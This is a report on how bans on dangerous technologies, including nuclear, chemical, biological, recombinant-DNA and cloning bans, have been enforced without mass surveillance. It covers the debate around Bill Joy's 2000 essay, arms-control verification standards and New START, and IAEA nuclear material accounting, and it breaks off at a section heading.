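# How bans on dangerous technologies have been enforced without mass surveillance

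## The claim that banning a technology requires watching everyone

Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, or to give it up, because it is judged too dangerous. Most states have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and nearly all have renounced chemical and biological ones. Dozens have made it a crime to produce a cloned child. For some years in the 1970s, the main American funder of biomedical research refused to allow certain gene-splicing experiments. Writers on new technologies often cite these bans as precedents, and dismiss them about as often. Much of the disagreement is about what a government would have to do, and whom it would have to watch, to enforce a ban.

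The argument took its present form in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in the magazine *Wired*. Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules), whose products might copy themselves, so that one mistake or malicious act could multiply. He also thought that individuals and small groups would be able to use these technologies without the large plants and rare materials that an atomic bomb requires. He thought the only realistic answer was to give up the most dangerous work by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

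Joy called verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement, "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He argued that it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been fairly easy to verify because military and civilian uses were reasonably separable and radioactivity revealed tests. He expected the new fields to be commercial from the start, and thought policing them would take a regime like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering cyberspace as well as laboratories. That regime is an awkward model, since the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. Joy also expected strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly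 for it.

### The replies of 2000 and after

His critics focused on enforcement. Max More, a philosopher who spoke for the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to improving human beings through technology, replied within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people, many of whom needed what the new technologies offered, would not agree to give them up. The world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which is comparatively easy to detect. A partial ban would disarm responsible developers and leave the technologies to everyone else, and coercion would only move the idea "from utopian fantasy to frightening dystopia". More added in a parenthesis that relinquishment would in practice bring "authoritarian control while still failing to achieve its purpose", but he left that objection for another essay.

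In an interview that June, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle said that a ban that is not completely effective "is not effective at all". He argued that if 99.99 per cent of developers comply, the remaining 0.01 per cent will still build the technology. An essay quoted in an online post, *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000), cited Iraq and North Korea and concluded that bans on research would require "a global police state even to fail plausibly". A reply in the magazine Reason added that a weapons programme is not very hard to hide even under treaties and verification, especially if its owners control the territory where they hide it.

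The most persistent critic was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first worried Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but thought the remedy was too broad. He argued that the general trend toward smaller components leads to nanotechnology, and that a myriad of separate projects are pursuing it. Abandoning the whole field would push the work underground and leave deadly expertise to the least responsible people. In April 2003, he told a U.S. House committee that nobody could relinquish nanotechnology without relinquishing essentially all technology, which would require "a Brave New World totalitarian scenario". A year later, in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) called stopping the three technologies "not feasible, at least not without adopting a totalitarian system".

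These complaints differ on whether a police state could enforce a ban. In More's view, and in the essay in the online post, even a police state would fail, so the loss of liberty would achieve nothing. Kurzweil's wording leaves open that a totalitarian system might succeed, and his objection is to the loss of liberty itself. His version is more interesting to test because he states what people would have to give up for a ban to work. This report calls it the totalitarianism objection, the claim that relinquishment could be enforced only by surveillance so pervasive that it would amount to totalitarian rule.

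Kurzweil thought that society would also need surveillance if the technologies went ahead. *Promise and Peril* lists "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations" among the protections required, and notes that intelligence agencies already used automated word spotting on a substantial flow of telephone calls. Merkle, in an opinion piece excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle in Spectrum*, proposed "distributed surveillance systems" to spot arms build-ups early. Both men wanted to meet dangerous technology with better defences, but those defences included a good deal of surveillance, so they were not offering a choice between a ban with surveillance and openness without it. If anything, letting many people lawfully hold a dangerous capability leaves more people to monitor than restricting it to a few.

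### Three premises

The critics mostly jump from the ban to the police state. Filling in the steps gives an argument with three premises:

1. **The perfection premise.** A ban on a dangerous technology works only if people obey it almost perfectly.
2. **The surveillance premise.** Only watching everyone can secure obedience that close to perfect.
3. **The totalitarian premise.** Watching everyone amounts to totalitarian rule.

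If all three premises are true, a ban works only under totalitarian rule. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

Merkle's 99.99 per cent is the perfection premise in its starkest form, and its force depends on a quantity he left out, which is how many actors could break the ban if they chose. Let *N* be the number of people or organisations able to do the forbidden thing, *f* the fraction of them who ignore the ban, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone stops it. The expected number of successful violations is then

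*N* × *f* × *s*.

If Merkle's figure of *f* = 0.0001 is right and every attempt succeeds, the expected number of violators is 0.02 when only the world's roughly 200 states have the means, which is one chance in fifty of any violation. When a million laboratories have the means, the expected number is 100, so a rate of obedience that is excellent among states is hopeless among laboratories. Joy and his critics agreed that the new technologies would be as widely available as in the second case, which is why so much of their dispute was about enforcement.

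Enforcement can also lower more than one term in the formula. Watching people lowers *s* by catching attempts in time, and may lower *f* by deterring some of them. Limiting access to a necessary material or machine to a few people lowers *N*. Professional norms and the lack of any good reason to want the technology lower *f* without surveillance. An argument that imperfect obedience makes universal surveillance necessary overlooks these other methods.

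How many violations a ban can tolerate depends on how much harm each one could do. An expected 0.02 violations is still alarming if a single one could end civilisation, but where a violation means one illegal laboratory or one cloned child, a ban that stops most attempts has mostly succeeded. The premise that a ban must be perfect is therefore plausible for self-replicating weapons but weak for much else. Where a ban can tolerate some violations, it matters little that preventing every one would take a police state.

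Whether the totalitarian premise holds depends partly on definitions. Mass surveillance is the routine monitoring of a whole population without suspicion of particular people. Kurzweil's remark about word spotting suggests that a democracy can do a fair amount of it and remain a democracy, though perhaps a worse one. Records of how bans were enforced cannot settle that dispute, but they can test the surveillance premise, which is a factual claim about what it takes to get people to obey a ban.

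### What a ban can watch

"Surveillance" covers activities that burden ordinary people to very different degrees. It helps to distinguish five kinds of monitoring by what is being watched.

*Monitoring of states* means observing governments from outside. It includes reading official declarations and using national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismographs. A seismograph can detect an underground explosion without collecting information about anyone's private life.

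*Monitoring of facilities* means placing inspectors, cameras or seals in particular plants and laboratories. Only the staff and owners lose privacy, and the owners usually complain about the risk to trade secrets.

*Monitoring of materials* means tracking a substance. Plutonium accountants, for example, check how many kilograms entered a building, how many left, and whether the difference is still inside.

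*Monitoring of transactions* tracks sales, shipments and payments, as when an exporter needs a licence to sell a certain kind of pump abroad. It stays narrow as long as the list of monitored goods is short. A government that screened every purchase by every citizen would be conducting mass surveillance, even if it never read anyone's mail.

*Monitoring of people* has the widest range, from a regulator licensing fertility doctors or running background checks on scientists who handle anthrax to a government listening to everyone.

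Most of this is targeted monitoring, limited to particular materials, facilities, transactions or licensed people. The claim that a ban requires watching everyone implies that targeted monitoring is not enough. This claim is stronger the less a banned project depends on chokepoints, meaning scarce materials, machines, skills or institutions that it cannot do without. Joy thought the new technologies would lack chokepoints because they would depend on ideas rather than on a material that must be mined, such as uranium.

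A government that monitors its whole population may catch a private group violating a ban, but the monitoring doesn't stop the government from violating it. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, notes that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons work after the 1972 treaty. Few states have watched their citizens more closely. When the likely violator is a state, domestic mass surveillance is nearly irrelevant, and other governments have to check compliance.

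### Five bans

Five existing bans give the surveillance premise something to answer to. They differ in whom they bind and in how anyone checks on them.

| Ban | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Since | Main tool of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons; helping others to get them | Member states, five of which may keep the weapons they had | 1970 | Safeguards: accounting, inspection and monitoring of nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
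| Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Member states, which must forbid the same to everyone under their jurisdiction | 1997 (signed 1993) | Declarations by governments and industry, checked by international inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins without a peaceful justification | Member states, which must also prevent such work on their territory | 1975 (signed 1972) | National laws, and complaints to the UN Security Council; no inspectors |
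| US guidelines on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) | At first, several classes of experiment; work outside set safety conditions | Institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health | 1976 | Loss of research funds; review by local committees |
| Bans on human reproductive cloning | Producing a child by cloning | Everyone in the countries that passed such laws | 1990s onward | Criminal penalties and the licensing of fertility clinics |

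The three treaties mainly bind states, so *N* is small. The cloning laws bind everyone in a country, and the DNA guidelines reached thousands of individual scientists, so both are closer to the situation that worried Joy. But neither concerns a weapon, and a society's success in enforcing a ban on cloning babies may be a poor guide to how well it could enforce one on engineered plagues.

None of the five bans covers a whole field. Nuclear power, the chemical industry, microbiology, gene splicing and fertility medicine all continued. Hughes agreed with Joy about the dangers but thought relinquishment quixotic. He concluded from the history of arms control that completely prohibiting a dual-use technology, one with both permitted and forbidden uses, has never been politically feasible. The five bans resemble what Kurzweil called "fine-grained" relinquishment, which he supported. His example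 was a proposed guideline asking nanotechnologists not to build devices that could replicate in a natural environment. Even if every ban in the table worked well, his objection to abandoning all of nanotechnology could still hold.

How much this supports Joy depends on what he was proposing. More took him to want an end to genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and every associated field. Joy's text is less clear, and its discussion of verification refers to relinquishing "certain" of these technologies. Narrow bans are easier to live with, but by Joy's own rule they should be harder to verify, because permitted work happens alongside forbidden work and looks much like it. Violations of a total ban would be easy to recognise, but the ban would be intolerable. All five cases are narrow bans, where one would expect permitted and forbidden work to be hardest to tell apart.

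### What would count as evidence

The claim that a ban requires watching everyone is stronger if a ban failed because people worked away from inspected sites and without recorded purchases, so that only monitoring the whole population would have caught them. It is also stronger if an apparently modest system turns out to have depended on intercepting communications in bulk, or if inspectors who began with factories ended up entering private homes.

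The claim that banning a technology requires watching everyone loses support if a ban held for decades with targeted monitoring alone, against actors who had both the means and a motive to break it. The motive matters because people will rarely break a law against something almost nobody wants to do, with or without enforcement. Some treaties may get credit for compliance that happened partly because the weapon was militarily useless or the product had no customers.

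Not every failure to enforce a ban is evidence that bans require watching everyone. Hughes blamed the troubles of nuclear control on the United Nations' inability to force Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate with inspectors and obey the rules. Where other countries knew about a programme but could not agree on what to do, the ban failed for a reason that more surveillance would have done little to fix. Cases where governments kept inspectors out don't support the claim either. Hughes notes that neither the United States nor Russia would accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections in their treaties on strategic nuclear arms. Monitoring fell short there because the two governments were guarding military secrets, which had little to do with the privacy of citizens.

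The objection that bans lead to totalitarianism assumes that a ban is worth having only if obedience is nearly perfect, and that nearly perfect obedience requires mass surveillance. A record of imperfect obedience would not disprove the second assumption. But if the bans were worth having despite the cheating, the first assumption would be false for those technologies, which would weaken the objection.

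A lack of known violations is the hardest evidence to interpret, because successful cheats stay hidden. It means more where inspectors visit often and measure carefully than where nobody looks. The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst of the five in this respect. It has no inspectors, so a decade of well-hidden cheating can look the same from outside as a decade of compliance.

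## Effective verification: how much cheating a treaty must be able to detect

The negotiators of nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow assumed that some cheating would go undetected, and argued about how much they could safely miss. Their answer is a practical alternative to Merkle's premise that a ban requires near-perfect obedience.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Carter administration defended the second SALT treaty on those terms. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, administration officials conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but expected to discover anything large enough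 to alter the nuclear balance in time to respond.

President Reagan's officials thought this standard too weak. According to Woolf (2011), *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, they believed that the Soviet Union might break rules even where it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it ignored such violations. Their new standard, "effective verification", also required detecting lesser violations. Yet Woolf notes that when the same officials testified in favour of their own treaties, the two standards sounded much alike.

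The best-known definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser. He gave it in 1988 while defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) quotes him as saying that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States wanted to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This definition does not cover minor violations and is very similar to Carter's.

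Nitze had explained what he meant by military significance in a December 1987 speech, which survives in the CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile, but said they could not test it, train troops to fire it or maintain a base for it without American intelligence noticing. He was counting usable forces, so a hidden missile without a trained crew would hardly count.

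How early cheating must be detected depends on how soon it would give the violator an advantage. The physicist Allan Krass observed in a 1985 book on verification that a violator must gain a significant capability and keep it secret until using it. The other side must also be able to respond effectively once it discovers the cheating. In 2010 American commanders were relaxed about Russian cheating largely because they could load spare warheads onto their own missiles and bombers. The United States had no comparable response to the Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Senate committee thought the country could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for attacks in a war.

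These conditions fit into one inequality. Let *D* be the time from the start of the cheating to its detection, *R* the time the other side needs to respond, and *A* the time the cheat needs to gain an advantage, with *D* and *A* both counted from the start. Verification is timely if

*D* + *R* < *A*.

The IAEA uses a related comparison when it sets detection goals for nuclear material. Only *D* depends on monitoring, and if *R* is very long, even immediate detection will not help. A government can shorten *R* by keeping forces in reserve, and a treaty can lengthen *A* by banning tests or limiting stockpiles. For example, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) allowed each side only 250 stored missiles for mobile launchers, which limited how far either could quickly expand its deployed force.

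The Senate committee noticed that Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence. A government that expects to be caught may never start cheating, so monitoring can work without catching anyone. This makes its success hard to measure, because few outsiders learn what a government considered and rejected.

### What the two sides watched

Early agreements depended on national technical means, mainly photographic satellites, radars and receivers that picked up signals from missile tests. In the 1972 SALT agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or hide its forces in ways that impeded them. The treaties never defined "national technical means". States kept the right to obstruct spying unrelated to a treaty, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called the boundary between permitted and prohibited obstruction very sensitive. The second SALT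 treaty, signed in 1979, banned encrypting test data where this would impede verification, but let the testing country decide which data the other side needed.

Satellites are less effective at monitoring missiles that move on trucks. The INF Treaty therefore let each side send inspectors to the other's territory to count missiles, watch them being destroyed, and revisit former bases at short notice. American inspectors were also permanently stationed outside the Votkinsk factory in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a plant in Magna, Utah. START kept the Votkinsk post so that inspectors could count new mobile missiles. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile stage had to leave through one gate fitted with scales and measuring devices. Months passed between missiles, and one American inspector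 called the work "very monotonous".

Even up close, the SS-20 was hard to tell apart from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons, since the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

START added a large exchange of data, and New START, its successor of 2010, simplified the system:

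| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead limit | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28: 15 to check declared data or suspect sites, 10 to check warheads on missiles, 3 at former sites | 18: 10 at bases with deployed weapons, 8 at other sites |
| Missile factories | Permanent watch at the gate | 48 hours' notice before a missile leaves |
| Data from missile tests | Almost all tests | At most five launches a year |
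| Serial numbers in the shared database | Mobile missiles | All missiles and heavy bombers |

The cut from 28 inspections to 18 under New START was smaller than it looks, because a single visit to a base could check both the declared data and the warheads. Russia also had fewer sites open to inspection, perhaps 34 by Woolf's figures, down from 60. Once a team named the base it wanted to see, the hosts had an hour to stop moving missiles out. They then told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts showed them its warheads under individual covers. Inspectors could also check the serial numbers they found against the database, which made it risky to slip an extra missile into a base.

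The two governments argued constantly over START, mostly about procedures and the cost of following them, but Russia stayed within the central limits throughout, according to *The New START Treaty*, a State Department statement to the Senate. The INF Treaty did worse after inspections ended. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) reports that they ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, and that Washington became aware of a Russian violation only after 2010. The response was also slow, and the United States did not withdraw until August 2019.

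The treaties' own measures applied to missile forces, their bases and their factories, not to ordinary citizens. National technical means fit this description less neatly. Woolf points out that both countries would operate them with or without a treaty, and that they collect a vast amount of information that no treaty requires.

### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its limits, inspections, data exchange and pledge not to interfere with satellites. Russia had already suspended the treaty in 2023. American officials could still assess Russia's compliance during the suspension, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. They judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of the year. An earlier assessment had ruled out large-scale activity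 above the limits. By Nitze's standard, uncertainty about a small excess is tolerable because the large excess is the one that matters.

In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States did not accept the offer. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In June the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published a sharp criticism of the treaty, noted that the United States still appeared to be observing its limits.

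There was no replacement by late September, when *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quoted the Kremlin's spokesman as saying that any negotiation would take a long time. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Any restraint since February has therefore been informal. Satellites can still observe silos and submarines, but no inspector can check how many warheads a particular missile carries.

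### Fifty warheads, or one

How much hidden cheating a treaty can tolerate depends on what weapons other states still have. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads while New START was in force, it would have had 1,600 instead of 1,550, about 3 per cent more. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate committee that additional Russian warheads would have "little or no effect" on the American ability to retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive regardless of the number. But if every state had given up nuclear weapons and one hid a single bomb, it would have a monopoly, and nobody could retaliate in kind. Monitoring that was good enough for New START could miss that bomb.

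In 1997, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and Arnold Kanter described high force levels as a buffer against imperfect intelligence, and expected the balance to become more vulnerable to cheating as those levels fell. A senator later read the passage into the Congressional Record (2010). George Perkovich and James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010) about a world without nuclear weapons, thought enforcement would be harder still. Even with perfect verification, other states would still have to deter or defeat whoever broke the prohibition.

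The INF Treaty complicates this. Its limit was also zero, but Nitze could accept a few hidden missiles because NATO was keeping about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe on other weapons. So parties to a ban on one technology can tolerate some cheating if they have other ways to protect themselves. A limit of zero also makes detection easier in one respect, because any missile an inspector sees is a violation, whereas under a numerical limit someone has to count them all. Nitze gave this as the reason START needed more inspection than the INF Treaty.

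### How small chances of detection add up

Monitoring that would probably miss a secret programme this year may still catch it eventually. If a programme has a 20 per cent chance of exposure each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it stays hidden for five years is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 per cent. The chance of exposure within five years is therefore

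1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The chance of detection within ten years is 89 per cent, so a state that needs a decade to build something useful is taking a large risk, even against mediocre intelligence.

The 67 per cent figure overstates how effective verification is, however, because exposure in the fifth year may come too late. If the programme takes five years to produce an advantage and the other side needs two years to respond, only exposure in the first three years leaves enough time, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. Cutting the response time to one year would raise the chance to 59 per cent without any extra monitoring.

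Treating each year's chance of detection as independent is also a strong assumption, because a well-chosen hiding place may stay good year after year. If half of all programmes face a 40 per cent yearly risk of detection and the other half face none, the average risk in the first year is still 20 per cent, but only 46 per cent of programmes come to light within five years. More years of the same monitoring would never find the programmes that face no risk, though a defector or a new kind of satellite might.

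The arithmetic is similar for random inspections. If inspectors check one randomly chosen missile ten times a year, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one with extra warheads when 5 per cent of missiles carry them, and about an 89 per cent chance when 20 per cent do. Inspections are therefore likely to miss small-scale cheating but detect large-scale cheating, which is roughly what Nitze's standard requires. The Senate committee made the same argument without the numbers. It also cautioned that a single wrong count might be a clerical error, because New START let missiles of the same type carry different numbers of warheads, so inspectors would need several wrong counts before they could infer a plan to cheat.

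### Too lax, or too elastic

Senator Jesse Helms led the attack on the INF Treaty in 1988, and his strongest argument drew on a disagreement within the American government over how many SS-20 missiles the Soviets had. According to press reports in the CIA file, the Soviets declared 650, while the CIA and the State Department had estimated between 550 and 600, and the Defense Intelligence Agency 1,000 or more. Helms charged that the Soviets were already concealing between 165 and 300. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defense secretary, replied that he did not know whether they had 200 more missiles, but that any hidden ones would soon become unreliable. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci likewise argued that missiles nobody could test would lose their military value.

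That reply does not really answer Helms's question of whether the declaration was true, but it explains why the treaty could survive without a definite answer. Years of inspection later showed that some American estimates of Soviet weapons production had been too high, so errors in those estimates probably accounted for part of the gap that alarmed critics.

Other critics were concerned with what happened after a violation was detected. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé warned that democratic governments might find it politically difficult to respond to a violation they had discovered. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quoted him and complained that Washington had since proved him right by letting Moscow keep the gains from its violations. This objection concerns *R*, so more inspectors would not address it. The Soviet Union did eventually admit and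 correct one violation, a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Senate committee suspected that the builders had chosen the illegal site mainly because a legal one would have cost more.

Another complaint is that "effective" can justify any verdict. Officials have to judge what cheating counts as significant, how fast the other side could move and whether it wants to cheat, and their answers tend to follow their politics. The preface to Krass warned that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. In 2002 the Bush administration signed a treaty limiting strategic warheads with no verification provisions because, as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld testified, neither side had an interest in evading it. DeSutter, who had been the State Department's verification chief under Bush, judged New START much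 less verifiable than START in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010). The Senate committee found New START "effectively verifiable", but admitted that Russia's deployed warheads would remain hard to count with certainty.

Defenders of New START replied that the alternative was no inspection at all. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told the committee that without the treaty the Russians would face no limits and the United States would have no insight into what they were doing. That is a good argument for ratifying the treaty, but it does not show that verification was effective. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that officials should say so if effective verification is unattainable, and that they can still pursue the agreement if it serves the national interest.

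The standard is elastic, but anyone who applies it has to make claims that others can dispute. Gates had to argue that submarines would survive a larger Russian force, and Nitze had to argue that an untested missile is of little use. A senator could ask an expert about either claim.

### The danger of being watched

More monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why arms control deals are uncommon when weapons are expensive and rivals should often prefer a deal that lets both spend less. They argue that a state has to reveal enough about its arms to prove compliance, and that the same information may help an enemy attack it. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds only the permitted missiles also learns where they are. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow,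 no agreement is possible, even when both want one.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. Soviet diplomats complained about it from the start. SIPRI's *Verification*, in its history of the first American plan for nuclear control (1946), recounts that they regarded inspection without disarmament as espionage.

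The Americans had similar worries about inspections. Nitze conceded that only "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which Washington would not accept on its own soil, could offer any hope of guaranteeing that no missiles were hidden. During the START talks, the American military preferred to leave sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty rather than let them be inspected.

Negotiators partly solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could learn. The covers on New START warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design, and the neutron detectors let inspectors tell two missiles apart without opening them. These methods work for narrow questions, such as how many warheads a missile carries, but they help less when inspectors have to search a whole country for something its government has never declared.

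## Counting nuclear material

The IAEA's system for monitoring uranium and plutonium is the most developed example of enforcing a ban by tracking a substance. Nearly every state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has signed an agreement letting IAEA inspectors check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Until 1991 the inspectors spent almost all their time confirming what governments had declared. Since then they have also had to look for what governments left out, which takes quite different methods.

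### Why the material is a chokepoint

A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction in which each atom that splits makes others split, all within a tiny fraction of a second. Bomb programmes have relied on two materials for this, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), neither of which can be mined.

Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variety that readily sustains the reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to about 4 per cent for most power reactors, and would have to raise it to at least 20 per cent to make HEU. The varieties of uranium are chemically almost identical, so the plants have to separate them by a weight difference of about 1 per cent, usually with long rows of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons. To extract it, a reprocessing plant has to dissolve intensely radioactive spent fuel behind thick shielding.

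Few organisations can make the material for a bomb, however many physicists understand how one works. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted 18 civilian enrichment plants operating in 11 countries in 2012, and five commercial reprocessing plants. Reactors give off heat that satellites can see, and reprocessing releases telltale gases. Centrifuge plants are smaller and give off much less, so a secret one is harder to rule out.

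### How much, and how soon

The standard agreement under the treaty, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of declared peaceful use. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The detection goals below are those listed by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

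| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

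For separated plutonium and HEU, these goals do not satisfy the timeliness inequality *D* + *R* < *A*. A state might finish the metal parts in ten days, and an inspector who arrived after a month would find the material gone. The conversion times are pessimistic because they apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly. A less prepared state would take longer, and the prospect of exposure within a month might deter any state. But inspection gives little warning against a well-prepared state that already holds the metal, which is one reason governments have tried to remove HEU from civilian sites.

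Some critics also think the IAEA's official figures for how much material a bomb needs are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards* argues that the real amount is several times smaller. If so, inspectors could meet every goal in the table and still miss enough material for a weapon.

### From the declaration to the inspection

Safeguards start with a report that each state must give of all the nuclear material its agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The state must also describe the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the description with the building, a step called design information verification. From then on, the state reports each month's receipts, shipments and other changes within 30 days of the month's end.

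The accounts resemble a stock-taker's. The IAEA divides a country's nuclear sites into zones called material balance areas, and in each zone the operator periodically counts or measures everything present. The difference between what the books predict and what the operator finds is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

Here *PB* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *X* what came in, *Y* what went out and *PE* the stock at the end. If a store began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds 109 kg, the MUF is 1 kg, which the operator has to explain. In a store of sealed fuel rods the MUF should be zero, because staff can count the rods. In a plant that handles powders and liquids it is rarely zero, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error.

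Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything on each visit. If a seal on a container is intact and matches its record, the inspector can rely on the last measurement. Cameras watch places such as spent-fuel ponds, where moving fuel is slow and conspicuous. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes newer tools, including laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area and software that reviews camera footage at seven Canadian facilities. Many devices send their data directly to the IAEA in Vienna. The people in the footage are mostly plant workers.

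Inspectors then visit to check the books, the seals and the material. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week elsewhere, though they may make some visits unannounced. The standard agreement limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points", and to 50 inspector-days a year at a reactor or sealed store. The host government can also reject a particular inspector.

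Operators still worry that inspections will expose their secrets. Kuperman and colleagues report that inspectors arriving at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant in 2004 found large parts of it behind walls and coverings, which the Brazilians said protected commercial information. The two sides agreed on access later that year. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security evidently applies to trade secrets too.

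### How many containers to check

Measuring every container in a large store would take too long, so inspectors pick some at random. Suppose the store holds *N* containers and someone has emptied *d* of them. If inspectors check *n*, each empty container has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping, and the chance that all *d* escape is roughly that number multiplied by itself *d* times. Setting the result equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspectors are prepared to accept, and solving for *n* gives

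*n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

Take a store with 200 containers, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium. A diverter who wants one significant quantity has to empty ten of them, so *d* = 10. If inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the theft, β = 0.1, and they need to check

200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) ≈ 41 containers.

Inspectors can therefore have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the removal of a bomb's worth of plutonium by measuring about a fifth of the store, because the diverter has to take several containers and each one is another chance to be caught. If each container held 4 kg, the diverter would need only two, and inspectors would have to check about 137. If each held 8 kg, the diverter would need only one, and inspectors would have to check 180.

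Someone diverting material might instead take a little from many containers. Almost any sample would then include a container that was short, but inspectors would have to measure accurately enough to notice a shortfall of, say, 5 per cent. They therefore combine quick radiation readings on many items with slower laboratory analysis of a few.

### When the error is larger than a bomb

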